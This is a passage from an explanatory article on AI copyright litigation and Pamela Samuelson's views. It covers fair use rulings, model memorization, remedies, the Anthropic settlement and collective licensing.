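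Samuelson thought Bibas had relied heavily on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* because he saw Ross and Westlaw as commercial products with the same purpose. She does not believe *Warhol* greatly narrowed fair use. In Colorado, she described a brief she and some colleagues had filed in the appeal. Bibas had compared an editor choosing what to put in a headnote to a sculptor deciding how to carve a block of marble. "I'm sorry, that's not even close," she said. She argued that if headnotes had any copyright protection, it was "super thin", and that the public's interest in access to the law mattered more.

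The Third Circuit disagreed on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised its prices as in line with Westlaw's, its executives hoped customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms switched.

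The decision was a clear defeat for Samuelson's position on headnotes, but it does less damage to her argument about generative AI. A chatbot trained on a million novels does not replace any one of them in the way Ross was meant to replace Westlaw. Even before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's system was not generative, that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the other lawsuits, and that Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from.

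But the ruling complicates her use of *Sega v. Accolade*. Like Accolade, Ross copied a rival's work to develop a competing product that contained none of the rival's protected expression, but Ross lost. One difference is that Accolade needed Sega's compatibility information, while LegalEase's writers could have made up their own questions. Generative models may be harder to defend than Ross in one respect, because Ross returned only public domain text, while a generative model can produce new stories or articles that compete for readers with the works it was trained on.

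Bibas had limited his decision to AI that is not generative, but Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the distinction "murky" and said the opinion gave little guidance on it. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court also stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, and that copyright lawyers expect to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately. The decision does not bind the judges in California or New York.

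Rights holders and their critics read the ruling differently. The Copyright Alliance published Kevin Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use and says the court got merger wrong. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. The court's own account of the facts gives the merger criticism some support. Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the language of the opinion they are summarizing and to limit a headnote to 800 characters where possible, so they have little room to vary the wording. But editors still choose which points to state and how much context to give, and the threshold for copyright is low.

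### The OpenAI cases

In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Authors Guild and novelists such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, who want to represent a class of book authors. The defendants say their models learn from the works without reproducing them. The publishers say OpenAI copied their work without a license and used it to make products that compete with it.

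Both sides want Stein to decide major issues without a trial. OpenAI (2026) moved for summary judgment in the book cases on 4 September, and the class plaintiffs moved for partial summary judgment a day later (*Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law*, 2026). Developers have filed similar motions in California. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, which concerns song lyrics, the court scheduled a hearing for 15 July 2026, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (2026). The *Mosaic* hearing was set for 30 October, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026).

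The US Justice Department supported OpenAI on fair use in a statement of 1 September. It argued that training language models is highly transformative and that courts should consider training separately from any infringing outputs, as Sag explains. This separation could matter a great deal for market dilution, because that theory locates the harm in outputs. Plaintiffs want courts to consider the whole system, from the works used in training to the outputs that may satisfy demand for those works. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government wants courts to adopt the separation as a practical rule, so that less depends on the facts of each case. The Copyright Office report had left more to those facts. Ross also pointed the Third Circuit to the statement, but Thomson Reuters replied that it did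 not support Ross's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost later that month.

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which Kang thinks is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. She reports that 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither. At least 44 discuss market dilution, and only the market for licenses attracted more comment. The Copyright Alliance, the Association of American Publishers and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the plaintiffs, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Authors Alliance, EFF and the American Library Association support OpenAI and Microsoft.

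Samuelson has become more cautious about the developers' chances, although she never thought they were certain to win. In 2023 she gave Stability a reasonable chance of winning. The abstract of her November 2024 talk at Stanford warned that judges might find the precedents less helpful than the developers hoped. In November 2025, five months after the developers' two victories, she still saw no simple case for either side. She and Christopher Sprigman also filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation. Hendrix lists it as supporting neither party, although Authors Alliance and EFF, whose boards both include Samuelson, support the defendants.

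## When do AI outputs or models infringe, and what could a court order?

A developer can be liable for its system's outputs even if a court finds that training the system did not infringe. The artists suing Stability AI claimed that every Stable Diffusion image is an infringing derivative work.

Samuelson rejected this claim in her 2023 article on the case, because an infringing output must take protected expression from an earlier work, not merely derive from one. The artists had conceded in their complaint that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image. Users can ask for a picture in the style of a named artist, but Samuelson thought claims about those pictures were weak too, since copyright does not protect style. The artist would have to identify a particular work and show that the output closely resembles its expression.

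US courts have mostly agreed with her. In 2024 a California judge dismissed a claim that everything OpenAI's models produce is an infringing derivative work, and in May 2026 a New York judge dismissed a similar claim against the music-generator company Uncharted Labs, as Lemley and Cooper report. But The New York Times and a group of authors have both defeated motions to dismiss with the narrower claim that some of OpenAI's outputs are substantially similar to their works.

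Samuelson expected some outputs to infringe and gave Mickey Mouse as an example. If the same picture of him appears in many training works, and the developer neither removes duplicates nor filters outputs, a prompt could produce an infringing image. In a July 2023 review for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new scholarship, she praised a Stanford paper on such filters. The paper suggested that developers who use filters would have a stronger fair use defense.

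Removing duplicates would not completely solve the Mickey Mouse problem, because copyright protects a well-developed character as well as each picture of it. A system trained on thousands of different drawings could show the character in a new pose, and the result could infringe without matching any of those drawings. Disney's suit against Midjourney concerns outputs of this kind.

### Who infringes, and who owns the result?

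In 2023 Samuelson suggested that the person who typed the prompt, rather than the developer, might be the infringer. She returned to the question in her Colorado talk and compared it with Universal's suit against Sony over the Betamax. Universal argued that everyone who recorded a program without permission had infringed, and that Sony was liable for helping them. Sony's lawyer began the Supreme Court argument by saying that Universal wanted to take away five million families' machines.

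Many plaintiffs accuse AI developers of helping others to infringe, so Samuelson reasoned in her slides that they must regard ordinary users as infringers too. OpenAI had 180 million registered users by the time of her talk. She gave the example of a user who asks for a picture of Iron Man at the supermarket. If that is fair use, the claim that the developer helped the user infringe may fail, as Universal's claim against Sony did.

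In Cox, the Supreme Court has since made these claims harder to win by requiring proof of intent. But before that ruling, Samuelson told the Silicon Flatirons audience that most AI plaintiffs rely on direct infringement, where the Betamax comparison helps developers less. Sony sold a machine and took no part in what people recorded with it, whereas OpenAI chose ChatGPT's training data and runs the system on computers it controls, so a court could decide that OpenAI makes the copy. That conclusion seems fairer when a user asks for a short story and unknowingly receives someone else's.

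Users may also want to own what they generate. Samuelson discussed this in a 1986 article on computer-generated works, which Lemley and Cooper quote. A national commission had dismissed the idea that a computer could generate new content as "too speculative to require serious consideration". She replied that some programs already made the selections that went into a work. She thought it would be ridiculous to give the programmer all the rights, since someone who put the whole English language into a program could then claim anything it wrote. The user, she argued, was at least the person who had most immediately brought the work into being.

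Under current US law, possibly neither of them owns it. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The applicant had credited a picture entirely to a machine, so the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool.

### Does the model contain copies?

Some plaintiffs say the model itself is an infringing copy. In 2023 Samuelson called the claim that Stable Diffusion contains copies of its training images "factually and technically inaccurate". She said the model's parameters represent concepts mathematically and do not embody the images as such. Later research on memorization shows that this is too broad a claim about generative models.

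A language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and usually many are plausible. When a model has memorized a passage, each token in the original is far more probable than the alternatives, so the model reproduces the passage nearly word for word.

In an extreme case from their own experiments, Lemley and Cooper gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated almost the entire 304-page book. The text was a 99.2% match, and most differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. Given the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the model produced hundreds of pages of that novel. But the same method failed with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Meta had trained on his book too, yet the model wrote a different story that used some of his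 characters' names.

The *Harry Potter* result was not a coincidence. The researchers also tested books published after the model's training, such as later volumes in the same series, and found that the model had at most about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of producing a passage from one of them, compared with over 95% for 50-token passages of *Harry Potter*. How much models memorize overall is less certain, with estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, depending on the model and the method. Newer models are not necessarily safer, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorized more of these books than two older Meta models of about the same size.

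Samuelson was writing about an image generator, and most of this evidence is about text, but Lemley and Cooper also cite research on extracting training images from diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion. Samuelson's statement is probably right about most of the artists' pictures, but it is hard to reconcile with her Mickey Mouse example, since a model could hardly reproduce a picture closely if it retained nothing of it. Samuelson (2024) was more careful the next year, writing in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* that models "do not generally contain recognizable expressions" from their training works, and that determined users can sometimes extract memorized content.

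Courts have reached different answers on whether a model is a copy. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's model was not an infringing copy of Getty's images. The court said that the model's parameters do not directly store the pixels of training images, which is close to what Samuelson had written. In the same month a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, and found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. That decision is under appeal. The rulings do not necessarily conflict, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of models, with different evidence.

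No US court has decided the question. In 2023 the judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI* dismissed the claim that a model is a derivative work simply because of its training data, but in 2024 he let the artists proceed with an amended complaint. Judge Chhabria called a similar claim against Meta "nonsensical".

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. The copyright statute requires a copy to be fixed in a material object, in a form stable enough to be perceived or reproduced. A compressed photograph qualifies even though some detail is missing, because the file produces the same picture every time. Microsoft Word can also produce *Harry Potter*, but it doesn't contain a copy of the book, because someone has to type in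 the text.

The difficult cases are books that a model outputs only once in a thousand tries. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably does not contain a copy of such a book. If it did, it would seem to contain the other 999 outputs too, even though those did not exist until someone ran the prompt. They acknowledge the objection that the memorized text does have a special status in the model, since it might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other outputs has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

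Others would apply a lower threshold. The Copyright Office has said that anything contained in a model's stored parameters is a fixed copy. Cooper's earlier article with Grimmelmann, *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), treats a work as memorized if the model's chance of producing a near-exact copy is too high to be coincidence. Lemley and Cooper accept that as a test of memorization, but not as proof of a copy in the legal sense.

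Under Lemley and Cooper's own test, a model could become an infringing copy without changing, because researchers keep finding better ways to extract text. They admit that this answer is unsatisfying and would prefer a rule that considers only whether the outputs infringe. That rule would suit developers. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in some of these cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared. But the test he and Cooper predict would not always favor developers, since it would make at least one widely distributed model a copy of several famous books.

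Even then, a court could treat a copy that users cannot practically extract as too trivial to count, or hold that keeping it in the model is fair use for the same reasons as training. If the court does neither, every copy of the model is also a copy of the book. This would be especially serious for companies like Meta that let the public download their models. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to treat those companies more harshly.

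### Destruction and injunctions

US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of materials used to make them. When Samuelson wrote her remedies article in February 2024, four of the 16 complaints explicitly asked for models to be destroyed. The New York Times went furthest, asking for the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles, although it sued only OpenAI and Microsoft.

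Samuelson saw several obstacles to a court ordering a model destroyed. A model is separate from the data used to train it, and courts had so far declined to hold a product unlawful just because its maker infringed at an earlier stage. With an open model such as Stable Diffusion, a court could order Stability to delete its own copies, but Stability could not recover the ones other people had downloaded. Judges also have discretion to refuse such an order, and might do so because much of the training data was lawful, the developer had invested heavily in the model, or its loss would harm the public.

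Memorization weakens the defense that a model is separate from its training data. If the model is itself an infringing copy, a court can order its destruction without connecting it to any earlier infringement. Removing only the memorized works would be less drastic, but Lemley and Cooper say this is very difficult, perhaps impossible to do completely, and can damage other parts of the model. Finding those works also takes a lot of computation. Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues used more than a year of GPU time to test about 0.1% of the books in Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated ebooks.

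In a podcast interview, Rozenshtein told Samuelson that he did not think any judge wanted to destroy the AI industry. Samuelson said that authors who are really worried about market dilution would want the models destroyed, because no one could work out fair compensation for all those authors. She did not predict what judges would do.

A court could instead issue an injunction, for example against further use of the works, though this too is at the judge's discretion. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement*. A preliminary injunction applies while a case is pending, so her refusal does not show what she would order if the publishers won.

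The plaintiffs in one class action against Alphabet asked for much more, including an "AI Council" to approve uses of the company's products in advance. Samuelson commented, "good luck with that". She thinks legislatures should decide whether to create regulators.

### Damages and the Anthropic settlement

Large damages awards are a more likely threat than destruction. Copyright owners who registered their works before the infringement began can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of actual loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Juries choose the amount, and the statute's only guidance is that it should be "just".

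Congress created these awards for owners who would find it too hard or expensive to prove their losses. Samuelson thinks they are difficult to justify at the scale of AI training. A developer may have copied millions of works, while the actual loss on each may be tiny or nonexistent. She warned that such awards could bankrupt most AI companies, though perhaps not Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows the sums involved. By Samuelson's estimate, Judge Alsup's class covered about 500,000 works:

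| Basis for payment | Per work | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $375 million |
| Settlement | About $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for ordinary infringement | $30,000 | $15 billion |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $75 billion |

The settlement is four times the minimum but only 2% of the maximum. Alsup had scheduled a trial on the pirated books for December 2025, and Samuelson thought a settlement must have seemed the safer choice for Anthropic. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) mentions potential damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, but damages that high would have required a much larger class.

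Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Some authors had objected that it was too small, but she said they were unrealistic about the risks of a trial. She awarded the lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested, far below the $375 million Samuelson had said they could receive. Two firms left out of the fee award are appealing, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. In November, the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, about 70% of each award.

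Authors may not receive the full $3,000 per book. Samuelson pointed out that publishers legally own many of the copyrights, so authors may have to share the money with companies that had not joined the original lawsuit. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing Anthropic separately.

The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, which the company certified it had not used in any commercial model, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the authors. It does not require Anthropic to destroy Claude, but it gives the company no license for future training, and authors can still sue over outputs. The $3,000 per book settles claims over how Anthropic obtained and kept its copies, not over training, which Alsup had already held was fair use.

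### Could collective licensing work?

Many rights holders would prefer a steady income to occasional damages. In a collective licensing scheme, one body licenses many owners' works and shares out the fees. Samuelson has doubts about every way of setting one up. She thinks Congress is too dysfunctional to require a scheme. A court could order one only for the parties before it, and in 2024 she thought even that would be inappropriate, because no existing body had permission from all the owners. A class settlement might create one, but a judge rejected such a settlement in the Google Books case.

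Voluntary licensing avoids these problems but has others. It is often unclear whether the author or the publisher owns the right to license training, especially under contracts signed before anyone had thought of it. Ownership records are even worse for material on the open internet. Outside music, the United States has few collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many owners. The Copyright Clearance Center offers licenses for AI training, but Samuelson doubts that it holds enough rights to do so on the necessary scale. Publishers and the Authors Guild think they would need an exemption from antitrust law to set prices together.

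Samuelson said that paying the owners of billions of works would be very expensive, whether each received 50 cents or $50. A mandatory license could also protect the largest developers from new competitors, which would have to pay from the start. Some of her European colleagues suggest taxing AI services instead. One of them would let everyone train freely and have AI companies pay into a fund that subsidizes authors.

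Publishers think licensing is practical. The Authors Guild, the Copyright Office and the publishers' trade association favor voluntary collective licenses. Developers already make individual deals with publishers, partly because publishers can supply the data as well as permission to use it. The Authors Guild expects the Anthropic settlement to encourage more licensing, since companies now know that piracy is costly.

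The settlement also provides some evidence that a payment scheme could find and pay the owners of most registered books. Authors and publishers have claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books the settlement covers, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement* (2026). But these books were relatively easy to trace because each had a copyright registration and either an ISBN or an Amazon number. Most photographs, blog posts and forum comments have neither a registration nor an identifying number, and their owners would have much less reason to file a claim for 50 cents than for $3,000. Licensing therefore looks practical for books, news and recorded music, but not for everything developers collect from the internet.
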